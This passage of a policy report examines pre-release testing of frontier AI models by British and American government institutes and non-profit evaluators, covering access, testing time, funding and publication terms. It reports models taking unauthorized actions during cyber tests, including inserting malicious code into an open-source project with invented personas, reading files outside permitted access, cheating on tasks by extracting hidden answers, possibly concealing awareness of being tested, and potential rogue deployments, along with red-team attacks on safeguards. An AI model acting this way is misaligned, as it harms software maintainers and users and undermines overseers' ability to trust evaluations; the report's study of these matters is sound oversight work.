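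Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology, that his department was dealing with bias and freedom of speech by other means. As examples, he cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge and the department's work on AI assurance. The Challenge is a program that backs "socio-technical" remedies for discrimination, meaning ones that consider how people use a system as well as how it works. He described the assurance work as ensuring that the economy adopts AI safely and responsibly.

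As Kyle describes them, neither program involves testing an unreleased model. Someone developing a remedy for biased hiring software can work with the software employers already have. The government therefore remained responsible for bias, but that responsibility moved away from the body with early access to models. It is also hard to see how either program would deal with freedom of speech.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from the institute's scope. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports his argument that the government had committed to tackling a range of harms through the institute, and that it was now unclear whether it still had a plan for them. He pointed to scandals over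 biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organization, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

Kyle's letter answers Birtwistle only in part, because it names programs without explaining how they would find bias in new models.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, raised a different objection that did not mention bias (Khlaaf, 2025). She welcomed signs that the renamed institute might investigate the dangers of using AI in defense, but feared that superficial scrutiny would clear these systems before they were ready. She wanted evaluation to be independent and "insulated from industry partnerships". The government had announced one such partnership in the same press release,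 an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and science. An institute that can test only the models companies choose to share will find Khlaaf's standard very hard to meet.

Bias researchers could still test public products, but they lost the prospect of a well-funded public body that might have run such tests before a launch. Before February 2025, they could have cited the institute's founding aims and asked it to add a test with distinctively Black and White names to its early evaluations. After that, the government could decline such a request by citing its press release.

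The exclusion is also narrower than the new name suggests. Since the change, the AI Security Institute has published work on whether chatbots misinform voters, whether models flatter their users and how much AI raises productivity at work. None of these is a security question in the usual sense, and the 2023 announcement listed misinformation right next to bias. A study of discrimination would have fit with this work, but no title in the institute's list of posts mentions one. This suggests that the government objected to bias as a subject rather than to social questions in general.

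Kyle justified the change by saying it matched what the public expected of such an institute. The change came the same week Britain and the United States refused to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris.

### The American request of September 2026

By the summer of 2026 the US government had begun to restrict who could use the most capable American models. In June it temporarily barred foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). In July the administration was deciding which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026).

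On September 1 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and offered it only to approved partners. Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was available only to a set of US organizations and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others. It did not submit the model to the British institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the British government's response, which did not address this: the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

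Both Jones and Kelly say this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. If Politico was right about Claude 3, it was only the first time since Anthropic began cooperating.

OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-6 Astra that same week after British testers had examined it. The company rated the model's hacking ability as "critical". The institute ran its tests with the model's filters against hacking switched off, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). At least one American company evidently thought at the start of September that it could still share a very capable model with Britain.

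Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic's decision nevertheless caused fears in Britain that frontier models would end up being reviewed only in Washington.

Politico offered an explanation on September 24, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which also has a leading role in the dispute over CAISSI, made the request. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior official gave Politico two reasons: the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and the developers were "American companies".

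The request itself is well supported. Politico's sources were that official and a person familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, but nobody has published the date of the request, so it may have come before or after that decision. On September 22, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. OpenAI refused to comment, so it is unclear whether the institute saw its two new models in time.

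The official also told Politico that testing in America first had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". This is hard to reconcile with the testing of GPT-6 Astra, unless the US government had finished its own tests before the British ones began.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the White House, according to the Reuters account in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute would keep its access. The Telegraph credited his lobbying, while Narayan credited a recent summit where King Charles hosted ministers and technology executives.

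Narayan was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The White House did not immediately comment, and neither government has published terms. The US may have given up on testing first, or it may have agreed to test alongside the UK.

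OpenAI, at least, is cooperating closely with the AI Security Institute again. On December 1 the institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which includes tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards disabled. An ordinary customer could not have run these tests, although the institute does not say whether testing began before the model's release.

### Access that rests on goodwill

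In 2024 the institute lacked access because companies were reluctant, but in September 2026 at least one company seemed willing and the obstacle was a foreign government. By then Britain had memorandums with both companies and a partnership with the US institute that was supposed to include sharing access to models. These written agreements did not prevent the request, and they gave Britain little more protection than Sunak's spoken ones had.

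The White House asked only for a delay, but a delay can remove most of the value of early access. Suppose a developer has a finished model four weeks before launch, and the American tests take the first three. The British testers then have one week, which is probably too short to get a serious problem fixed. If the American tests take all four weeks, the British testers can't start until after the release.

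A law would help with some of this. Parliament could make testing by the institute a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain, so a company could no longer reply, as Meta did in 2024, that it answers only to American rules. But such a law would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not offer to British customers. And a developer facing a British law and a conflicting request from the White House could delay its British launch.

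Relying on goodwill also has merits. Without any legal power, the institute went from one known pre-release test in the spring of 2024 to regular work with the leading developers. The American request failed within three weeks of becoming public, probably in part because the institute has a lot to offer. It finds flaws that developers want to fix and has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart. The two institutes had also jointly tested a Chinese model, Kimi K3, as recently as July.

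Most other outside testers have much less bargaining power. A small non-profit that studies discrimination has no minister to lobby the US government on its behalf, and since February 2025 it has had little reason to expect the institute to test for bias.

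## What the two institutes tested before release

The published descriptions of the agreements give little detail about what testers would do with an unreleased model. Two joint reports from late 2024 describe the testing in detail, one for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other for OpenAI's o1. Both models are long out of date. The accounts from 2025 and 2026 focus more on flaws in developers' safeguards and how they were fixed.

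### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on October 22, 2024, and the institutes published their findings four weeks later. According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, engineers, scientists and subject specialists from both institutes had the model for an unspecified "limited period". Anthropic received their findings before the launch.

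The institutes ran separate tests that together covered four domains: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. They compared the results with those of three models that were already public: the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Releasing a new model adds less danger if an attacker can already get the same help from a public one.

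Both institutes tested hacking with "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. The US institute ran 40 public challenges ten times each and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 (32.5%), one fewer than the best comparison model.

The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them developed privately, partly to reduce the risk that the model had seen the answers in training. The upgraded Sonnet solved 90% of the challenges suited to a technical person with no security background, compared with 82% for the earlier version. At "apprentice" level (one to three years of professional experience), it solved 36%, compared with 29%. When it failed, testers sometimes gave it hints to see how much human help it needed. On one difficult challenge, it consistently found two of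 the three weaknesses but could not complete it even with more hints.

In biology, the US institute asked multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. The model did worse than human experts on most sets of questions. But once the testers connected it to software for handling genetic sequences, it slightly outperformed the experts on questions about DNA and proteins. The UK institute withheld its biology findings.

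Both institutes also tried to get around the model's refusals, mostly with known techniques, and usually succeeded. The UK institute concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. Earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other public systems.

### One capability test, step by step

In one harmless task, the US institute asked the model to build a program that recognizes marine wildlife in underwater photographs. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI explains how such a task works.

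1. The testers set up an isolated virtual computer with the starter code for a basic program. They tell the model what to improve and how they will score it.
2. Their software sends the model a description of the task, a list of the tools it can use and a record of everything it has done so far.
3. The model writes out some reasoning and proposes an action, such as changing the code or training the program again.
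4. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. No single action may run for more than ten minutes.
5. The cycle repeats until the model submits its program or reaches 60 messages. It can't submit during the first third of that allowance, which pushes it to keep improving.
6. The testers score the finished program on data that the model did not have. They convert the score to a scale on which 0% is the basic program and 100% is the best known human result.

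Over five attempts at this task, the upgraded Sonnet averaged 65%, the earlier Sonnet 44% and GPT-4o 29%. Each model's scores had a spread of 18 or 19 points, so five attempts were too few to firmly establish which was best. Across all nine tasks of this kind, the upgraded Sonnet averaged 57% and the best comparison model 48%, a difference the institute did not consider statistically significant.

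A government security test included wildlife photographs because the skills used to work with them can also be used to build other AI systems. A model that refuses to hack could still help someone develop one that will.

### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1 on December 5, 2024, and the institutes published their results on December 18. This time they tested three domains and left out safeguards. According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, specialists from the NSA and CISA helped the US institute with the hacking tests, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

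On the 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. It solved every challenge that any of the comparison models solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved. On other tests, it mostly matched the comparison models or did worse. It succeeded 50% of the time on the UK institute's software engineering tasks, compared with 67% for the best comparison model.

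That low score may reflect the version tested more than the product. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that the early version had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. They adapted their testing software to compensate and made no claims about other versions of o1. The early version also lacked some protections that OpenAI planned for the public release.

The summary puts o1's success rate on apprentice-level hacking challenges at 36%, but the technical report puts it at 46%. If the UK institute again used 14 such challenges, as in the Sonnet test, the difference is about one challenge, and percentages from such a small set are imprecise.

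### The limits the institutes acknowledged

In both reports, the institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a sign of whether a model was "safe or appropriate for release". They called the findings "preliminary in nature" and said their methods were still evolving. They also expected users to find better ways of working with the models after launch and, in Sonnet's case, more thorough ways around the safeguards.

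Cost also limited the tests. The institutes spent much less on running the models than they would have paid people to do the same tasks. A user willing to spend more could give a model more attempts or build better software around it.

Most of these limits would make a model look less capable than it was. A high score on a hacking test was therefore fairly good evidence of ability, but a low score was weaker evidence that the model was harmless.

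The scores also changed between reports. In November, the upgraded Sonnet averaged 57% on the US institute's AI development tasks. In December, the institutes compared o1 with a group of models that included Sonnet, and the highest average in that group was 49%. If the US institute ran Sonnet again, its average fell by at least eight points because of either chance or a change in the setup. This makes small differences between models hard to interpret.

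### Fixes made in 2025

By 2025 both institutes were working with developers over months, and some of this work continued from one launch to the next. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of this work on September 12, 2025.

The US institute had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute's team used that access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released version. They found two new security flaws that, in some circumstances, could have let an attacker take control of the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The team's demonstration succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the team's report.

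The UK institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models without some of their protections, and the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off some defenses so the testers could examine others separately. The teams met about once a week, and when OpenAI strengthened a safeguard, the institute attacked it again.

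The testing produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Depending on the weakness, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its rules, or retrained the systems that detect dangerous requests. The UK institute believed the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Some of the flaws would have been much harder for an ordinary attacker to find, because the institute had inside information and OpenAI had disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

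Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a similar account. Both institutes tested several versions of the company's "constitutional classifiers", systems designed to detect attempts to get around a model's safeguards, before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found weaknesses before and after deployment. Anthropic patched some of them, but one attack led it to restructure its safeguards. It had given the testers models with every level of protection, from none to full, and live classifier scores showing how suspicious each attempt appeared.

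These are the companies' own accounts, and both benefit from looking cooperative. But they admitted to specific failures, and UK AISI welcomed the two posts and directed its readers to them. UK AISI said this work is meant to help governments understand AI's risks and help developers make their systems more secure. The second purpose is easier to observe from outside because fixes are more concrete than improvements in officials' understanding.

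OpenAI concluded that continuing cooperation can be more valuable than a single test before a launch. The fixes support this, because in 2025 the institutes could test a safeguard again after the developer had changed it. In 2024 they had delivered a set of scores, and neither report records what the developer did with them.

### More capable models in 2026

AI models have become better at hacking since the 2024 tests. In the UK institute's tests that year, the upgraded Sonnet failed all eight tasks that involved planning and carrying out attacks and required at least apprentice-level skills. In 2026, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from beginning to end, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By September, OpenAI was releasing GPT-6 Astra, which could find unknown flaws in many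 well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI describes this ability in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document on the model's risks and safeguards.

Testing such models can be risky. That summer the UK institute ran cyber tests with internet access on and the developers' safeguards off. In 10 of the 122 runs, the models took a total of 19 unauthorized actions, 17 of them involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. In one case an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

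Anthropic attributed the episode partly to failures in security controls and partly to the model's behavior. The government test led the company to pause some outside cyber evaluations and tighten its containment and monitoring. Selected customers already had access to Mythos 5.

Developers do not always identify the tester. Anthropic reported that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. The company rated this as low severity but did not name the partner. The partner was probably not the UK institute, which had not received the model before release, but it could have been the US institute or a private evaluator. This finding is therefore hard to count as evidence about government testing.

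### Which harms the published tests covered

| Published | Tester | Model or product | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Both institutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Biology, hacking, software and AI development, safeguards against dangerous and criminal requests |
| December 2024 | Both institutes | o1 | Biology, hacking, software and AI development |
| September 2025 | US institute | ChatGPT Agent | Attackers taking over a user's session |
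| September 2025 | UK institute | ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Safeguards against biological misuse |
| September 2025 | Both institutes | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Safeguards against misuse |
| 2026 | UK institute | Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | Hacking |
| June 2026 | US institute | Claude Fable 5 | Safeguards against hacking |
| Summer 2026 | UK institute | Mythos 5 and others | Hacking, including unauthorized actions |
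| September 2026 | UK institute | GPT-6 Astra | Hacking |

None of these accounts describes a bias or discrimination test. The closest were the safeguard tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which the UK institute included requests about self-harm, fraud and violence. Those tests measured whether the model would help with a harmful request, not whether it treated people differently because of race or sex.

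The institutes had enough access to test for bias in 2024 but did not do so. They could send the models thousands of questions, which is all that a hiring test with changed names requires. The British government had also not yet excluded bias from its institute's work. At least for unreleased models, the published tests fit Ian Hogarth's remark that the institute had focused on security from the start.

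The choice of experts for the o1 test supports the same conclusion. The US institute consulted experts from agencies for intelligence, cybersecurity, health research and homeland security, but none from an agency whose main job is to enforce civil-rights law.

A practical argument for testing bias later was that the version of o1 the institutes received lacked some of its final protections and made formatting errors, so its answers about job applicants might have differed from the public model's. A tester could address this by running the test early and repeating it after launch, when it would need no special access.

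The institutes may have run bias tests that they never published. The UK institute withheld its biology results for both models, and the US institute, which stopped publishing in 2026, has completed far more evaluations than appear in the table. However, there are probably few unpublished bias tests, because the 2026 agreements concern national security and the UK institute has said that bias is outside its remit.

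### Whether a test has changed a release

The published accounts contain many examples of developers fixing flaws that an institute found before release, but none of a pre-release finding leading a developer to delay a launch, restrict who gets the model or cancel the release.

Both institutes found that they could usually defeat Sonnet's safeguards and told Anthropic before the release, but Anthropic still released the model. This may have been reasonable, because the model was below expert level in most of the biology tests and close to existing models at hacking, so weak safeguards gave users little new capability. The same result would be far more serious for a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

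A fix made before release can matter as much as a delay. The UK institute attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards for about two months before ChatGPT Agent came out, and some of the resulting improvements were probably in the product at launch, though OpenAI did not specify which. The two flaws the US institute found in ChatGPT Agent are weaker evidence for early access, because its team was attacking a product already on sale.

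In June 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the US government used export controls to ban foreign users from both models. This is the clearest case of the government changing a model's availability. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The controls ended on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

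A report by researchers at Amazon prompted the controls. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic thought the danger was small. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, but all eight other models Anthropic tried, some of them much weaker, could do the same. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work.

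The US institute helped test the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the institute's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Their opinion may have helped end the suspension and put the model back on the market, though Anthropic does not claim this.

OpenAI attributes its strictest internal controls on GPT-6 Astra to the Hugging Face break-in and its own judgment that the model might reach the highest level of hacking ability on OpenAI's scale. The safety overview that opens the system card does not say that a government test changed the launch.

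All this evidence comes from what companies and governments chose to publish. A developer that briefly delayed a launch after hearing from an institute would have little reason to announce it, and the US institute can no longer publish its own account. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff to help with the testing, but it did not promise to hold back a release if those partners objected.

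## Non-profit and private evaluators, and the European code that sets terms for them

Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to the British institute but let other outsiders test the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and its general-access version, Claude Fable 5.1, says that METR's results were consistent with the company's own view of how far the model could automate AI research. Anthropic ran most of the other tests itself, including those for bias.

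Other developers divide the work in much the same way. The outside evaluators they name mostly look for dangerous abilities or misaligned behavior, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. None of the following work concerns discrimination. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, and Apollo Research looks for scheming. SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, tested two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In the fall, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents.

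### What METR and Apollo Research received

OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards removed, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up the software that lets the model write code, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR used the model only through an API, so this was black-box access, though METR had much more information than a customer gets.

METR wanted to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol. To do this, METR gives a model software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and works out the length of task that the model completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the model's cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

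- If cheating counted as failure, the time horizon was about 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If cheating counted as success, it was more than 270 hours, which is beyond what the tasks can reliably measure.
- If METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR considered none of these figures robust. It based its main conclusion, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI itself had shared.

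Apollo Research also had early access to GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Apollo found that the model wrote about being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 had. The model may have noticed tests less often, or it may have noticed them without writing it down. METR had seen the model reason a good deal about its test environment, which makes the second explanation a bit more plausible. It would also be more worrying, because a model that knows it is in a test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

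METR's work on Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, was narrower. METR (2026) had the model for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks, including a low-budget version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. It wanted to know whether AI was already dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic, and whether Opus 5.5 would do so. It did not examine the model's alignment or check whether Anthropic had complied with its own safety policy.

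A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The company explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the information and report their conclusions.

On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR disagreed with the company about its early warning threshold, which METR thought those models had plausibly crossed.

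### Days rather than weeks

The time allowed for testing has varied widely and has not clearly grown. Most of the figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who collected them from public documents with the help of an AI model and spot-checked the results. They cover only tests whose length was disclosed.

| Model | Released | Tester | Time for testing |
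|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Apollo Research and the UK institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days |
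| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

The longest well-documented test was METR's evaluation of GPT-5. METR received a first checkpoint on July 10, 2025, and gave OpenAI preliminary results on August 1. OpenAI released the model on August 7. METR's work took about 15 business days, less than the European code's guideline of 20.

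Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the deadline was short. Anthropic gave Apollo one checkpoint on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26. Apollo decided that it would need a significant amount of time to develop the right experiments. Anthropic launched the model on February 5 without Apollo's assessment and reported Apollo's decision in the model's system card.

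A deadline like that hurts some kinds of testing more than others. A team with a finished set of hacking challenges can run them in three days. In Apollo's field, a model may recognize an old test, so the evaluators need time to build new ones.

### Who pays

METR takes no payment for evaluating models. It relies on donations, but does not accept money from AI companies or gifts made or directed by people who work at frontier developers. Its funders include foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income advising the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks under contract. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in commitments raised in six months of 2026, roughly seven times the annual budget of the US government's institute.

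METR does accept a great deal of free model use from the companies, for its evaluations and for its own research and engineering, and it discloses this. Free use is a weaker tie than a fee, but METR would face a large bill if a developer withdrew it.

METR can also work without a developer's help. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, three of which had no company involvement. All three covered downloadable models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. To test a closed American model without the developer's cooperation, an evaluator has to wait for the release and use the public version with its filters in place.

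Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet its list of evaluators includes Accenture, with its billion-dollar contract, alongside METR and SecureBio. Accenture, which has annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, could survive losing that contract, but the managers who run the contract might find it hard to give the client bad news.

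### Who can change the report

METR has worked under quite different publication terms in a single year, sometimes with the same company.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR received | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Report on four companies' internal AI, February to March | Their most capable internal models, with raw reasoning, and non-public information | Redact its own information or leave the project, but not approve the report |
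| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Final and safeguards-removed versions, raw reasoning | Review and approve |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | 10 business days of API access | Review and edit, with METR signing off on the final text |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact |
| AI research at Anthropic, November | Extensive non-public data | Redact non-public information, with METR free to disclose that it had happened |

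As far as outsiders can tell, companies have rarely used the strongest of these powers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic could have vetoed their review but redacted nothing, and that their conclusions stayed the same. OpenAI removed material from METR's report on GPT-5. METR's Lucas Sato later listed the cuts, which included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist, and said they did not affect the report's conclusions or tone.

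METR has also published unfavorable findings. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, and found that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion (METR, 2026). This is good evidence that METR controls its own judgments.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

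Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, had explained why such gaps matter. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods yet for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so an evaluator's overall verdict is worth much less than the evidence behind it. If evaluators publish that evidence, developers can learn from one another, and scientists with no stake in the industry can join the debate. Outsiders can also tell which evaluators do good work, which makes it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

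Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, because a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research could help a rival do the same. But the employee-like access that let METR see the evidence also left its report with a lot of material it couldn't publish, more than an evaluator with only an API key would have to withhold.

### Goodwill and its price

No American law gives METR or Apollo a right to test companies' models, so both need the companies to keep inviting them. METR has been unusually open about how this dependence affects its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined internal systems at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to stop.

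A footnote describes the compromises. Any company could leave the project silently before approving the release of its information, and the public might never have learned that it took part. METR objected to redactions only when it had fairly strong grounds. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR says that it stands by its conclusions, and that it made these choices partly because it needed good working relationships. A reader commented under the post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

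Evaluators may also be unable to describe their own access. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know which developer METR is working with, and they use codenames.

METR's access to models became a point of contention in the summer of 2026, in the comments on an online essay, *Model access for third-parties*. Some researchers had found that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 blocked ordinary safety research, and they asked whether METR had a version without them. A METR employee answered that METR had said nothing publicly about its access beyond what it had said about models in its published evaluations. Others asked whether METR could at least complain if a developer refused it access.

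The employee thought so, though this was a guess by someone who develops METR's methods and does not run its evaluations. METR would usually raise the matter in its report on the model. Before a release, it would complain to the company. If poor access meant that METR could not rule out an imminent catastrophe, it would go to the government. The employee added that METR is not very adversarial with developers from day to day, and that as long as it has editorial control, it has options it chooses not to use.

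Commenters offered two defenses of the silence. The first was that an organization known to have special access becomes a target for hackers. This concern has some basis. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, for public models, and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. The second defense was that if developers' special arrangements were public, more organizations would ask for the same, and developers might then regret helping anyone. Critics replied that companies could easily say no, and that safety groups were making the companies' arguments for them.

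The critics have the stronger case in this second argument, at least from the viewpoint of groups that still lack access. A small group that studies discrimination would want to tell a developer that it had already given METR a version without filters, but it can't if METR's access is secret. Disclosure is also possible, since someone in the same discussion said plainly that Apollo did not have Fable without its strict filters on AI research.

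The evaluators' bargaining position has probably improved since then, because several companies have now publicly promised outside assessment and few organizations are qualified to do it.

### Attempts to standardize the terms

If each evaluator negotiates its own contract, the one that makes the fewest demands may get the most work. Common minimum terms would make it harder to win work this way.

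AEF-1, a standard that Conrad Stosz and colleagues published in 2025, sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, covering evaluators' independence and access. Under the standard, evaluators should have enough technical access to assess whatever they are evaluating, and evaluating a substantially new system will often take at least 20 business days. By that measure, most of the tests in the table of testing times were too short. Charnock and colleagues expect shared standards to save time by reducing negotiation between companies and evaluators, but they point out that AEF-1 does not specify what kind of access an evaluator needs in each case.

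In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose the more ambitious step of having auditors check a whole company, including its security, internal use of AI and decision-making, much as financial auditors examine a company's books. The paper grades these audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" by how much confidence they justify. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the lowest level the best that current practice achieves and the top two not yet feasible.

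Several of their proposals address the problem of goodwill directly:

- auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit
- standard terms of engagement would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor
- people who move between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, would have to wait for a cooling-off period
- a non-profit "auditor of auditors", working to standards approved by the government, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation
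- companies could correct factual errors in a draft but could not influence its conclusions

These would discourage companies from punishing critical auditors, but audits would still need funding, and the paper calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. Its authors include staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work and influence if companies adopted the plan. These authors also know better than most people where the present arrangements fail.

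The proposed audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI or help with self-harm. If a model marks down applicants with certain names, that arguably counts as unintended behavior. But the examples in the paper's summary are about errors, theft and attacks, so an auditor could follow the paper without testing for discrimination.

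### What the European code asks for

The European Union has gone further than either proposal. In July 2025, the European Commission published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives developers a recognized way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones.

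Before such a model goes on sale in Europe, a signatory has to assess its systemic risks, and as part of this it must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model alongside its own staff. There are two exceptions:

1. The new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. This spares developers from repeating everything for a small update.
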